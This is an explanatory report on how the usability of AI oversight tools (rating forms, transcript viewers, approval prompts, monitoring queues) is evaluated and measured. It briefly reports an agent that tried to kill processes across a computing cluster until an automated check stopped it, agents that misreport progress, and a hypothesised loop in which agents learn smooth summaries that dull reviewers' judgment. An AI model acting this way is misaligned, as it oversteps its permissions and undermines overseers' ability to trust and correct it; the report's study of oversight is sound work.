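# Usability evaluation of the tools human reviewers use to oversee AI outputs

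## What tools do human reviewers of AI use?

Human oversight of AI means checking what an AI system writes or does and stepping in when something is wrong. Reviewers do almost all of this through software, such as a form to fill in, a log to scroll through, or a box with an "allow" button. Usability evaluation, a branch of human-computer interaction research, tests how well people can do a task with a given piece of software. With oversight tools, the task is to judge the AI correctly, so evaluators compare how many of its mistakes people catch with different interfaces.

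A reviewer is anyone who judges an AI's output, whether a paid rater, a researcher, or a user who has to approve a product's next step. Reviewers can pass faulty output, which is a miss, or object to sound output, which is a false alarm. How serious each mistake is depends on the task, and reviewers do most of these tasks with four kinds of tool.

### Rating forms

Some raters use a page that shows a short conversation with a chatbot and two possible replies, and they click the better one. For example, they might compare two answers to a question about how long cooked rice keeps. AI companies collect many of these choices to train their models, and ChatGPT sometimes asks its users to make them too.

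Raters do a fair amount of reading before they click. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a study of a redesigned rating form, describes the steps. The rater reads the conversation and both replies in full, works out which passages correspond (often going back and forth), weighs each difference, and then chooses. Some forms require more. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had raters score each reply from 1 to 7 and then rank all the replies to a question.

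Suppose a rater is comparing two replies, and one wrongly says that the rice will keep for a month in the fridge. A rater who misses the error and prefers that reply accepts a faulty reply and rejects a sound one with a single click. On a form that scores replies one at a time, a rater can make either mistake without the other. With either form, one wrong click does almost no harm, but the same mistake made by many raters does.

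### Transcript viewers

An AI agent is a system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A transcript is the full record of one run by an agent. It typically contains the task instruction, the agent's running commentary, its tool calls and the tools' output, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. The institute, a government body that tests AI models, analysed transcripts of 6,390 runs on 71 hacking exercises, and many of the transcripts were as long as a novel.

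A researcher who reads the transcript of a failed run has to decide why it failed. The exercise may have been too hard for the agent, the agent may have refused on safety grounds, or a bug in the test may have stopped it. One agent in the institute's set refused in 10% of its attempts. Suppose an agent with that refusal rate makes 100 attempts, refusing in 10 and succeeding in 45. Its pass rate is 45%, but it succeeded in half of the attempts in which it didn't refuse. A researcher who misses the refusals will underestimate what the agent can do, which is the more dangerous error in a safety test. If the researcher instead blames a bug for a failure that was the agent's own and discards the run, the score will be too high, and somebody may spend a day looking for a bug that doesn't exist.

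Researchers also read transcripts to check how agents behave, because two agents with the same pass rate can differ in how often they misreport their progress or take disruptive actions.

### Approval prompts

Claude Code is a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In Manual mode, it stops and asks the developer for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The developer must then decide whether to allow the action, usually in the middle of other work.

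There is often very little on the screen to decide with. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of the designs in use, describes the bulk of such prompts as a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks like routine installation and in fact authorises whatever code the script happens to contain. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises developers to ask which files, accounts or machines a command touches, whether they could undo it, and whether it might expose a password or key. These are sensible questions, and one line of code may answer none of them. (Some prompts in Claude Code will explain the command and its risk if the developer presses Ctrl+E.)

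Approving a harmful command can do far more damage than blocking a sound one. If the developer blocks a sound command, the agent loses a little time or finds another way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a near miss inside the company, in which an agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster. The deletions queued to follow would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors, but an automated check stopped the agent.

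Given those stakes, developers should refuse whenever they are in doubt, but they mostly approve. Anthropic's users approve 97% of these prompts, and other developers switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports and found 80 in which users had let the agent act without asking. It attributes this to the number of uninformative prompts.

Partly for this reason, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in August 2026. A second AI model now checks each risky action in the developer's place. Prompts to the developer resume after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and a few actions, such as deleting critical folders, normally trigger a prompt in every mode. Developers on the default setting therefore see fewer prompts than they did a year ago, though the remaining ones are presumably harder to judge. Anthropic still recommends that people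 review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Monitoring queues

An operator in charge of many agents can't follow each one, so they watch a list of alerts from a program that flags any run that looks odd. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) lists unusual behaviour and mounting cost as typical triggers. The operator opens an alert, reads the part of the run that triggered it, and decides whether to dismiss the alert, investigate further or stop the agent.

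An operator can miss a real alert by dismissing it, which lets the harmful run continue, or raise a false alarm by halting sound work. It helps to separate these mistakes from the monitor's. When the monitor flags a harmless run and the operator dismisses the alert, only the monitor has made an error. The alert still takes up the operator's attention, though, and *Agent-Native Applications* warns that people review less well when requests come too often or under time pressure. The monitor's misses are harder to deal with because those runs never enter the queue for the operator to judge.

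Some review queues contain outputs that users have already seen. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's chats with 159 students. Each tutor had to read the anonymised logs of at least five conversations a week and write feedback on the assistant's behaviour. Tutors could therefore spot a wrong explanation only after the student had read it. Faas and colleagues call this asynchronous oversight, as opposed to synchronous oversight, in which a person watches live and can step in immediately. They expect asynchronous oversight to spread because it scales.

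### Usability and the accuracy of the judgment

The standard definition of usability comes from the International Organization for Standardization's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO 9241-11, 2018). It defines usability as the extent to which particular users can reach particular goals with a product, in a particular setting, effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction. Effectiveness is the "accuracy and completeness" with which they reach those goals. Efficiency is how much time, effort, money or material they use to get the result. Satisfaction is how far their physical, mental and emotional responses to using the product meet their needs and expectations.

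ISO treats usability as an outcome of use and expressly not as a property of the product, so the same transcript viewer can be usable for the engineer who built it and nearly useless for a contractor on their first day. The standard also uses the term "use error" for an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a result the user didn't expect or the maker didn't intend. The user may never notice the error, and the term deliberately doesn't assign fault. Approving a destructive command because the prompt hid its effect fits this description.

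A reviewer's goal is a correct judgment, so effectiveness means accuracy. Accuracy should come first among ISO's three components of usability because the other two, efficiency and satisfaction, can improve while it gets worse. An "approve all" button, for example, would make review very fast and might well be popular, but it would approve every faulty answer. A reviewer who passes a faulty answer sees the next item load just as it would after a correct decision, whereas someone who books the wrong flight soon finds out. Reviewers' own impressions, including their confidence, are therefore weak evidence of their accuracy. If confidence fits anywhere in ISO's scheme, it belongs under satisfaction.

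In studies of real tools, a gain on one measure has not always meant a gain on the others. Raters using the form that Shi and colleagues designed became more accurate but slower. Tutors found their work more stimulating when Faas and colleagues gave them a filter for choosing which conversations to read. That is a real gain in a repetitive job, but it doesn't show whether the tutors caught more bad explanations. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that evaluators measure detection, the quality of the intervention, time, mental load and recovery, and not count the presence of an approval button as oversight.

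One measure of reviewers' accuracy is the catch rate, the share of faulty items they flag. A reviewer who flags everything scores 100% on it, so researchers also look at false alarms and at sensitivity, which is how well a reviewer tells faulty items from sound ones.

### Overreliance

A reviewer can miss a fault because it is hard to find on the screen. Even when the fault is in plain view, the reviewer can accept it because the AI seems competent. This is called overreliance, which means accepting an AI's output or advice when it is wrong. Psychologists call the underlying tendency to go along with machines "automation bias".

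*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects findings on the shortcuts people take when judging AI output. Users take fluent prose or citations as a sign that an answer is accurate. Experienced developers assume that an agent will follow its stated plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. People also agree more readily with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. The paper also argues that long use of AI weakens the skills needed for oversight. This is a position paper's thesis, based on studies of other kinds of automation and fairly early evidence about language models, and it is less settled than the findings on shortcuts.

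Overreliance means accepting output when it is wrong, so a high approval rate can't establish it by itself. Accepting correct output is sensible, and Anthropic concedes that most of the commands Claude Code's users approve are probably safe. To show overreliance, a researcher has to know which items were faulty and whether reviewers accepted them.

### Where a wrong judgment goes

Developers use the ratings as training data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they commonly train a second model to predict which replies raters will prefer, then adjust the chatbot towards replies that score well with it. A newer method, direct preference optimization, trains the chatbot directly on the rated pairs. Raters' random errors partly cancel out over thousands of pairs, but errors they share do not. For example, if raters regularly prefer the more confident of two replies, the chatbot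 learns to sound confident.

Mitchell and colleagues think approval prompts could contribute to a similar feedback loop. Tired people approve quickly. If a developer counts those approvals as successes and trains on them, the agent may learn to produce smooth summaries and easily skimmed plans, which further weaken people's judgment. This could happen without bad intent from anyone, though they present it as a risk and haven't shown it happening in a deployed product.

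Reviewers' judgments about transcripts affect evaluation results. The AI Security Institute reports pass rates from its pre-release tests of models in fields that include chemistry, biology and hacking. If a reviewer misread a batch of refusals as inability, the model would look less capable to anyone relying on those figures.

An approval takes effect at once, so a reviewer who approves a command that deletes files can't reconsider after it has run. Ratings and transcripts allow time for a second look. In the tutors' study, the statistics lecturer held back the tutors' feedback until it was clear how good the feedback was and how it might change the assistant.

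### The law and its standards

In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively (consolidated text, European Commission's *Article 14* page). Providers must also enable those people to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely on a system's output automatically. High-risk systems include certain uses in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine, but usually not a form for rating chatbot replies or a programmer's approval prompt. Lawmakers have postponed these duties, and an annotated edition of *Article 14* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

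The Act leaves the detail to technical standards, and no finished standard for Article 14 yet requires providers to test an oversight screen on actual reviewers. The closest candidate is a European draft, EN 18229-3. The German standards institute DIN published its edition as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October 2026. The draft has a clause headed "Testing for automation bias", but the heading alone doesn't show whether the tests must involve people. A parallel international draft, listed by DIN as *Information technology* (2025), offers only guidance. ISO 9241-11 defines usability but prescribes no method for evaluating it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from a simple checklist to expensive studies of whether the oversight works. With a checklist, a provider could comply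 without watching a reviewer use the screen. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) suggests that empirical testing might be the "gold standard" but expresses doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would prescribe it for every high-risk system, given the cost.

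## How is an interface's effect on accuracy measured?

A provider who wants to go beyond a checklist can measure an interface's effect on accuracy by running an experiment that counts reviewers' mistakes. Expert inspections, user observation and questionnaires don't measure accuracy, but they cost less, and some can explain mistakes that an experiment only counts.

### Expert inspection

In a heuristic evaluation, usability specialists judge an interface against established design principles, without needing reviewers to take part. For example, a specialist might notice that an approval prompt cuts off a long command before the name of the folder to be deleted.

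How many usability problems evaluators find depends on what they know. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, analysed eleven studies of finding faults in interfaces. In one study, three groups inspected the same telephone banking system. On average, a single evaluator with no special training found 22% of the known problems, a usability specialist found 41%, and a specialist who also knew that kind of interface found 60%. A usability specialist who has never read an AI agent's transcript will probably also miss problems in a tool for reviewing transcripts.

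An inspection identifies likely problems, but it can't show how many reviewers would approve a harmful command only because of the cut-off text.

### Think-aloud sessions

In a think-aloud session, people say what they are thinking as they work through realistic tasks with the tool. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran such sessions with twelve employees of a large technology firm, who were using an interface for supervising a web-browsing agent. One participant noticed that the agent had taken its prices from somewhere other than the official website but continued anyway, saying "I'm just gonna trust it." An accuracy score would have recorded only whether the final answer was right. The session showed that this participant had seen the warning sign and ignored it, so making it more prominent might not have helped.

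Thinking aloud may also make people check more carefully, and it certainly makes them take longer. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues included the talking in the time for each task, so those times don't show how long a normal review takes. They dropped the requirement to think aloud in their final, controlled study.

Evaluators often run these sessions with about five people. The usual justification is a formula that Nielsen and Landauer fitted to their eleven studies:

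share of problems found = 1 − (1 − L)^n

Here n is the number of users (or inspectors) and L is the chance that one of them reveals the average problem. Each user misses a given problem with probability 1 − L, so if users are independent, all n miss it with probability (1 − L)^n. L averaged 0.31, and at that value five users find 1 − 0.69^5, or about 84%, of the problems.

However, L varied between studies, from 0.12 to 0.58. When L is 0.12, five users find only 47% of the problems, and it takes fifteen to find 85%. The 0.12 figure came from a suite of office programs, in which fifteen users ran into 145 problems, 76 of which affected only one person. A large monitoring console may be more like that suite than like a simple rating form. The well-known 85% also covers only problems that affect at least 31% of users on the tasks in the test, according to MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really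 Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?*

A test with five users can't measure an error rate, whatever the value of L. An evaluator can discover a problem by seeing it once, but has to count many attempts to learn how often it happens. Suppose a badly worded prompt leads one developer in ten to approve a harmful command. There is a 59% chance that none of the five developers will approve it and the problem will go unnoticed. If one does approve it, the observed error rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 72%. A reviewer who misses a fault also often looks comfortable, so an observer who doesn't know where the faults are will see nothing wrong.

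### Questionnaires

The System Usability Scale (SUS) consists of ten statements, and people rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5. The odd-numbered statements are favourable, such as "I think that I would like to use this system frequently", and the evaluator subtracts 1 from each answer. The even-numbered ones are unfavourable, and the evaluator subtracts each answer from 5. Each statement then contributes 0 to 4 points. The evaluator adds these up and multiplies the sum by 2.5 to get a score from 0 to 100, which is not a percentage. For example, someone who answers 4 to all the favourable statements and 2 to all the unfavourable ones scores 10 × 3 × 2.5 = 75.

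In *SUS*, John Brooke describes the System Usability Scale, which he released in 1986, as a quick measurement of how people perceived a system's usability. It therefore can't capture mistakes that reviewers haven't noticed. One of its ten statements is "I felt very confident using the system", so a tool that makes reviewers wrongly confident gains points. According to HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025), Brooke's 1996 paper on the scale reported no test of its reliability or validity, but he has since called it "extremely simple and reliable".

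The NASA Task Load Index (TLX) measures how demanding people found a task. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, usually from 0 to 100. For performance, a higher number means worse performance. They also pick which dimension contributed more to the load in each of the fifteen possible pairs. A dimension's weight is the number of times they pick it, and NASA describes the overall score as a weighted average of the six ratings.

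Many evaluators skip the pairs and take a plain average. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) attributes this to the time that weighting takes and to studies in which the two scores were highly correlated, but warns that they can differ greatly in particular cases. As an invented example, suppose someone who has just read a long transcript gives these ratings:

| Dimension | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
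| Mental demand | 80 | 5 |
| Effort | 70 | 4 |
| Time pressure | 60 | 3 |
| Own performance | 30 | 2 |
| Frustration | 55 | 1 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 |

The plain average is 50 and the weighted average is 65, so a study has to state which it used. Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues, in *Weight watchers*, describe weighting as the procedure for tasks on which the six dimensions are not roughly equal in importance. That is surely true of reading transcripts, which is nearly all mental work. But each dimension appears in only five of the fifteen pairs, so mental demand can make up at most a third of the total weight.

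A low workload score is ambiguous in any case. A clearer screen will lower it, and so will giving up on checking.

### Controlled comparison

In a controlled comparison, people review items with two interfaces, and the researcher knows which items are faulty. The researcher keeps everything else the same, so a difference in mistakes must come from the interface or from chance. The faulty items may be real AI failures or may contain seeded errors, which the researcher deliberately inserts.

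Comparing two interfaces while keeping everything else the same takes care. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues rebuilt the existing interface without its chat and live browser, so that the two versions differed mainly in how they presented the agent's work. They also wrote the new version's highlights and checklists by hand. Designers call this a "Wizard of Oz" study, because a person does the job of software that doesn't exist yet. It's a cheap way to test a design early, though the finished product might highlight the wrong things.

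Researchers then calculate the catch rate, H, and the false-alarm rate, F, which is the share of sound items that reviewers flag. Both rise if reviewers simply become more willing to flag items.

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate reviewers' skill from their readiness to object. It assumes that each item arouses a certain amount of suspicion and that the reviewer flags whatever exceeds a personal cutoff. Suspicion about sound items follows a bell curve. Suspicion about faulty items follows a second curve of the same width, further up the scale. The distance between the centres of the curves is the reviewer's sensitivity:

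d' = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from its centre. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(5%) is about −1.64. A reviewer who flags sound items as often as faulty ones has a d' of 0 and might as well be guessing. The position of the cutoff gives the response bias, which is the reviewer's general readiness to flag or to approve:

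c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

A positive c means that the reviewer is reluctant to flag, and a negative one means the opposite.

Here is an invented case. Reviewers check 1,000 transcripts, 20 of them faulty, with each of two interfaces.

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (H) | 60% (12 of 20) | 75% (15 of 20) |
| False-alarm rate (F) | 5% (49 of 980) | 15% (147 of 980) |
| Share of flags that are right | 20% (12 of 61) | 9% (15 of 162) |
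| Correct judgments overall | 94.3% | 84.8% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.90 | 1.71 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.70 | 0.18 |

B's users catch more faults only because they flag more transcripts. They are slightly worse than A's users at telling faulty transcripts from sound ones, so catch rate alone is a misleading way to compare the tools. The model predicts that if A's users lowered their cutoff until they raised 147 false alarms, as B's users did, they would catch about 16 faults, one more than B's users. The team could therefore keep A and ask its reviewers to flag more readily. Whether a few extra catches are worth about a hundred extra false alarms depends on how much harm a missed fault does, which d' doesn't measure.

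The share of correct judgments is a poor measure when faults are this rare. Someone who approved all 1,000 transcripts without reading them would be right 98% of the time, more often than the users of either interface.

The formulas assume that the two curves have the same width, which may not be true. A reviewer who catches every fault has an infinite z(H), so researchers commonly add half a case to each count before they calculate. The example also treats its rates as exact, but in a real study a difference between 12 and 15 out of 20 could easily be due to chance.

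### How many judgments a study needs

Suppose reviewers judge correctly 75% of the time with an old interface and 82% of the time with a new one. A researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5% significance level, needs roughly 540 independent judgments per interface. The standard approximation is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.82 × 0.18) / (0.82 − 0.75)² ≈ 536

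The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. A slightly more exact version of the formula gives 540. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a difference half as big takes about four times as many judgments.

Few studies of oversight tools come close to that size. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) found almost exactly this gap, but with 56 judgments per interface it wasn't statistically significant. A study that small can reliably detect only a difference about as large as a jump from 75% to 94%. When it finds "no significant difference" in accuracy, the new interface may have helped, had no effect or done some harm. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge that their controlled study of twelve people had low statistical power, but they report effect sizes with confidence intervals, which show how uncertain the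 results are.

Catch rates are even harder to measure, because only faulty items count towards them. If the base rate (the share of all items that are faulty) is 2%, a researcher has to show reviewers 27,000 transcripts to get 540 judgments of faulty ones. Most researchers raise the base rate instead, and both of these teams made half of the agent's answers wrong. This takes much less work, but it probably makes reviewers look better at catching faults than they are, since people tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare.

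The figure of 540 also assumes that the judgments are independent, but judgments by the same person usually aren't, because a careful reviewer will tend to do well on all of them. Suppose each reviewer makes ten judgments, with a correlation of 0.1 between them (an invented but modest figure). If each reviewer uses only one interface, ten judgments carry about as much information as five independent ones. The study then needs around 1,030 judgments per interface, or about 200 reviewers in all.

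A within-subject design, in which every reviewer uses both interfaces, needs far fewer judgments. A careful reviewer scores higher on both interfaces, so carefulness cancels out of the comparison. With five judgments per person on each interface, the requirement falls to about 490 judgments per interface, or roughly 100 reviewers. This holds only if everyone gains about the same amount from the new design. If some people gain a lot and others nothing, the researcher needs more people, and extra judgments from the same people won't help much.

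Zhang and colleagues accounted for repeated judgments with a mixed-effects model, a form of regression that here gave each participant their own baseline accuracy and each task its own difficulty. This analysis suits 112 judgments by 14 people. But everyone reviewed the same eight tasks, and neither the model nor another hundred participants could make up for that. To learn whether an interface helps people review web agents' answers in general, researchers need more answers as well as more participants.

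### Where the right answers come from

All these calculations need a ground truth, the answer that researchers treat as correct when they score a judgment. Researchers who seed errors know what and where those errors are, but the items they treat as sound can contain other faults. A reviewer who finds one of these is scored as having raised a false alarm. Planted faults may also be easier to spot than the ones an AI makes by itself.

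Researchers who use an AI's own mistakes often take the right answers from a benchmark. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used AssistantBench, a collection of web research questions, and had to update some answers because the facts had changed. Other answers depended on assumptions, for example that the parcel in a question about shipping prices wasn't going to a home address. The researchers also had participants check how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, where the daily price varies and residents of Washington State pay a different rate. A reviewer who rejects an agent's answer because the agent assumed the wrong day or state may have a valid objection and still be marked wrong.

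In the same team's second study, participants could mark an agent's answer as correct or incorrect, or say they had insufficient information to tell. During the study, the researchers realised that "insufficient" was a reasonable response to several tasks. One of them decided which tasks those were before analysing the results, because a researcher who changes the scoring after seeing the results can, even unintentionally, choose a rule that favours the new design. Deciding this before the study began would have been safer still.

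Zhang and colleagues avoided most of this trouble by leaving out tasks with no single correct answer. This makes their accuracy scores less ambiguous, but the scores don't cover requests such as restaurant recommendations, where the user has to judge whether the agent's choice suits them.

Where no answer key exists, researchers ask experts to label the items and report inter-rater agreement, which is how consistently different people label the same items. Raw agreement can be misleading because some of it may be due to chance. Two annotators checked 532 passages that Zhang and colleagues' software had picked out as evidence, and they agreed on 91% of them. Most of the passages were valid, so two people assigning labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed on about 76%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement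 beyond chance, here (0.91 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76), or about 0.63. Even a kappa of 1 wouldn't show that the labels were right, since two annotators can share a misunderstanding.

### Practice, order and being watched

People who use two interfaces in one sitting get better at the task or get tired of it. If everyone started with the old interface, any improvement from practice would look like an advantage of the new one. Researchers counterbalance the order, so that half the participants start with each interface, and use every task with both. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did this in their controlled study. In the earlier study, each of three designs had its own three tasks, so the design with the best score may have had the easiest tasks.

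Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the same eight tasks in the same sequence and had two groups alternate between the interfaces in opposite order. Each task was therefore done with both interfaces, though the researchers acknowledge that learning effects may remain. Counterbalancing also can't correct for learning that carries over in only one direction. Someone who learns from a checklist what to look for may go on looking for it in a plain log, which makes the two interfaces seem more alike than they are. Giving each interface to a separate group avoids this but requires many more participants.

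Participants also know they are being tested. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a researcher was present throughout and had asked participants to submit correct answers. The team concedes that people may have checked more than they would in everyday use. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, many participants redid the agent's task in a browser, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't put in that much effort in daily life.

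Studies like these measure how well reviewers can do when they are trying. To measure how well they do in routine work, an employer could mix seeded errors into the normal queue after telling reviewers that this will happen, but not when. For approval prompts, the employer would first have to make sure that the planted command can't run.

### The comparison with medical devices

Medical device makers already have an international standard, IEC 62366-1, for designing and evaluating a device's usability as far as it affects safety (IEC, 2020). Its process ends in a "summative evaluation", which must produce objective evidence that people can use the finished interface safely. The manufacturer must decide beforehand what will count as safe use. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, points out that the standard doesn't strictly require a test with users, though its companion document describes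 one as the general practice.

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), which is nonbinding guidance, recommends testing the final design in realistic conditions with people who represent the real users. The test should include every critical task, meaning one that could cause serious harm if a user does it wrongly or not at all. Participants should get the same training as real users, then wait at least an hour or so before the test, so that they have time to forget some of it. The manufacturer's employees shouldn't normally take part. FDA doesn't accept thinking aloud in these tests, because people don't use devices that way. Testers should record "close calls", in which someone makes a dangerous mistake but recovers in time, and interview participants afterwards about what went wrong.

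The FDA asks for at least 15 participants from each group of users, whereas Nielsen (2000) suggests three or four per group for finding problems in a product with two kinds of user. The FDA bases its minimum on an experiment by Faulkner (2003), who tested a piece of software on 60 people and then repeatedly drew smaller groups from the results. Groups of five found 86% of the known problems on average, but the worst group found only 55%. With groups of fifteen, the worst found 90%.

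A test with fifteen people is too small to establish an error rate. If all fifteen developers refused a harmful command, the true share who would approve it could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. The test's aim is to find which part of the interface led someone to make a serious error, fix it and test again. FDA states that the purpose isn't to measure how often an error occurs. A maker of approval prompts could use this procedure almost unchanged, but would need a much larger controlled comparison to claim that developers catch more harmful commands with one prompt than with another.

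FDA revised its human factors guidance in August 2026, for the first time in ten years. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) describes the changes as mostly terminological and the expectations for validation tests as unchanged.

A companion document sets out when manufacturers should send FDA the test results. At a public briefing on it, FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), officials said they would expect a new validation study for an infusion pump that gets a new touchscreen. For software that detects lesions in the gut, a short statement and a summary are enough if the manufacturer improves the detection algorithm but doesn't change the screen. That rule would be risky for tools that people use to review AI. A new model can make rarer or subtler mistakes even when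 the screen stays the same, so a catch rate measured with the old model may no longer hold.

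## What do usability tests find wrong with rating interfaces?

Researchers have tried two of the cheaper methods, expert inspection and watching people work, on the forms that raters use to judge AI-written text. They found many faults, mostly ordinary web-form mistakes that would be easy to fix. It is hard to tell how many wrong ratings those faults caused, because the researchers didn't compare the ratings with known right answers.

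### Expert inspection of four published forms

In *Lessons from a User Experience Evaluation of NLP Interfaces* (2025), Calò, Penkert and Mahamood asked three usability experts to inspect four rating forms. The forms came from three papers on text generation published between 2018 and 2022, and the raters were crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks).

The experts judged each form against the seven principles of ISO 9241-110, a usability standard. Under these principles, a form should suit the task, explain itself, behave as people expect, be easy to learn, leave the user in control, tolerate mistakes and keep people motivated. The experts scored each principle 0 if the form didn't meet it, 1 if it partly did and 2 if it did.

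| Form | What raters did | Mean score (0 to 2) | Mean without "suits the task" |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralREG | Rated a text's fluency, grammar and clarity | 1.19 | 1.06 |
| Figurative language | Judged whether an idiom or simile was plausible in a story | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Baseball comparison | Compared two summaries of a game | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Baseball fact-counting | Counted the facts that a table of statistics supported or contradicted | 0.29 | 0.28 |

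The last column corrects for a flaw in the study. The experts marked down the figurative language and fact-counting forms for having no submit button, but the button was missing only because Calò and colleagues had moved the forms from Amazon's crowdwork site to an ordinary web server, and they acknowledge that the lower marks were unfair. Without the affected principle, the top two forms score nearly the same and the two baseball forms tie.

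The three experts also disagreed a lot. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.339, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the figurative language form it was only 0.041, so that form's middling score averages very different opinions. With so few experts and so little agreement, the scores can't reliably rank forms with similar scores.

The individual faults are better evidence than the scores, because anyone can open the form and check them. Several could plausibly lead to a wrong rating:

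- The NeuralREG form had questionable default answers. A rater who overlooks a question with a default submits a score they never chose.
- The fact-counting form put the name of each drop-down menu inside the menu, so the name disappeared once the rater picked a number. A rater who had swapped the supported and contradicted counts would have had trouble noticing.
- The figurative language form put a "1" beside "plausible" and a "2" beside "not plausible", for no apparent reason. Its raters also couldn't clear an answer once they had given one.
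- The NeuralREG and baseball comparison forms didn't check what raters entered, and raters couldn't reopen the instructions after starting.

Other faults were more likely to annoy raters than to mislead them. The NeuralREG form didn't mark its required fields, for example, and two of the forms didn't show raters their progress. Calò and colleagues think many of these problems would take minimal effort to fix, which seems right for adding a progress bar or a link back to the instructions.

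The experts may also have missed some faults. They were asked to imagine being a rater and try every option, but not to do the actual rating, so they were unlikely to discover what becomes confusing or tiresome by the twentieth text.

### Watching people rate

*Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts* is a preprint that the German research organisation Fraunhofer released in February 2025. Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues watched 20 participants rate eight short AI answers to the question "Why are listening tests conducted?" Four language models had written the answers from a passage on the institute's intranet.

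Each participant used one of four forms, with five people per form. The first group scored every answer from 1 to 5 on ten criteria. The second group said whether each answer met each criterion. The third group chose the better of two answers, and the fourth chose the best and worst of four.

Most participants had trouble finding the instructions and the definitions of the criteria. To read a definition, they had to hold the mouse over a small "i" icon until a box appeared, and many missed the box because of the delay. If they clicked the icon instead, the page jumped back to the top. Some found the definitions only after the experimenter told them where to look.

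A rater who hasn't read the definition may judge the wrong thing. In this study, "honesty" covered correctness, faithfulness to the source, relevance and completeness. *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, a companion paper by Popp, Keck and colleagues on the same 20 people, reports that 45% had difficulty deciding whether a text was honest. Participants thought of honesty as something emotional, or said they would need to know the writer's intent.

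Better placement would have solved only part of this problem, because the definitions were also hard to use. The definition of "context adherence" used the term "closed-domain hallucinations", a technical name for claims that the source text doesn't support. Participants also struggled to tell readability from fluency, even with definitions of both. Some couldn't complete the task until the supervisor in the room had answered their questions, and crowdworkers at home don't have that help.

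The other common complaint was scrolling. The 1-to-5 form listed its questions one below another, so participants had to scroll up to reread the texts and down again to answer. All five people who used it found this frustrating and wanted the texts to stay in view.

Mertsiotaki and colleagues redesigned that form because it had every problem they had seen on the others. They added an introductory page and replaced the pop-up boxes with definitions that unfolded when a rater clicked a criterion's name, which they made blue and underlined like a link. They put the source and the AI's answer side by side in a panel that stayed on the screen. They also put all ten scales into one grid, which halved the length of the page.

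Five new people then rated the same eight answers with the new form. Nobody complained about finding or reading the texts, so the panel seems to have worked. Two of the five still had trouble finding the definitions. Another struggled to pick out the intended answer once the scale's labels had scrolled out of view. This could directly cause a wrong rating, and was probably less likely on the old form, where each question had its own labels. Designers therefore need to test the repaired form as well as the original.

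### Did the redesign improve the ratings?

Mertsiotaki and colleagues believe it did. They report fewer ratings in the middle of the scale, longer written comments, more time on the task and closer agreement between raters. None of these measures accuracy, and each has another possible explanation.

The number of middle ratings (3s) fell from 59 to 33 out of 400 in each group, or from about 15% to 8%. The researchers interpret this as a weaker tendency to retreat to the middle of the scale, though 3 is sometimes the right score. Each group had five people, who each gave 80 ratings (eight texts on ten criteria), so one participant who favored 3s could account for the whole difference. The redesign also changed the labels on the scale. The old form had separate labels for each criterion, while the new one asked how far raters agreed with a statement, and wording alone can affect how often people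 choose the middle.

Participants wrote an average of 177 words of comments on the new form, compared with 52 on the old one. The new form asked them to explain their decisions, while the old one invited comments on almost anything, so the clearer request probably accounts for much of the increase. These explanations can help researchers understand why raters disagree, but they don't make the ratings correct.

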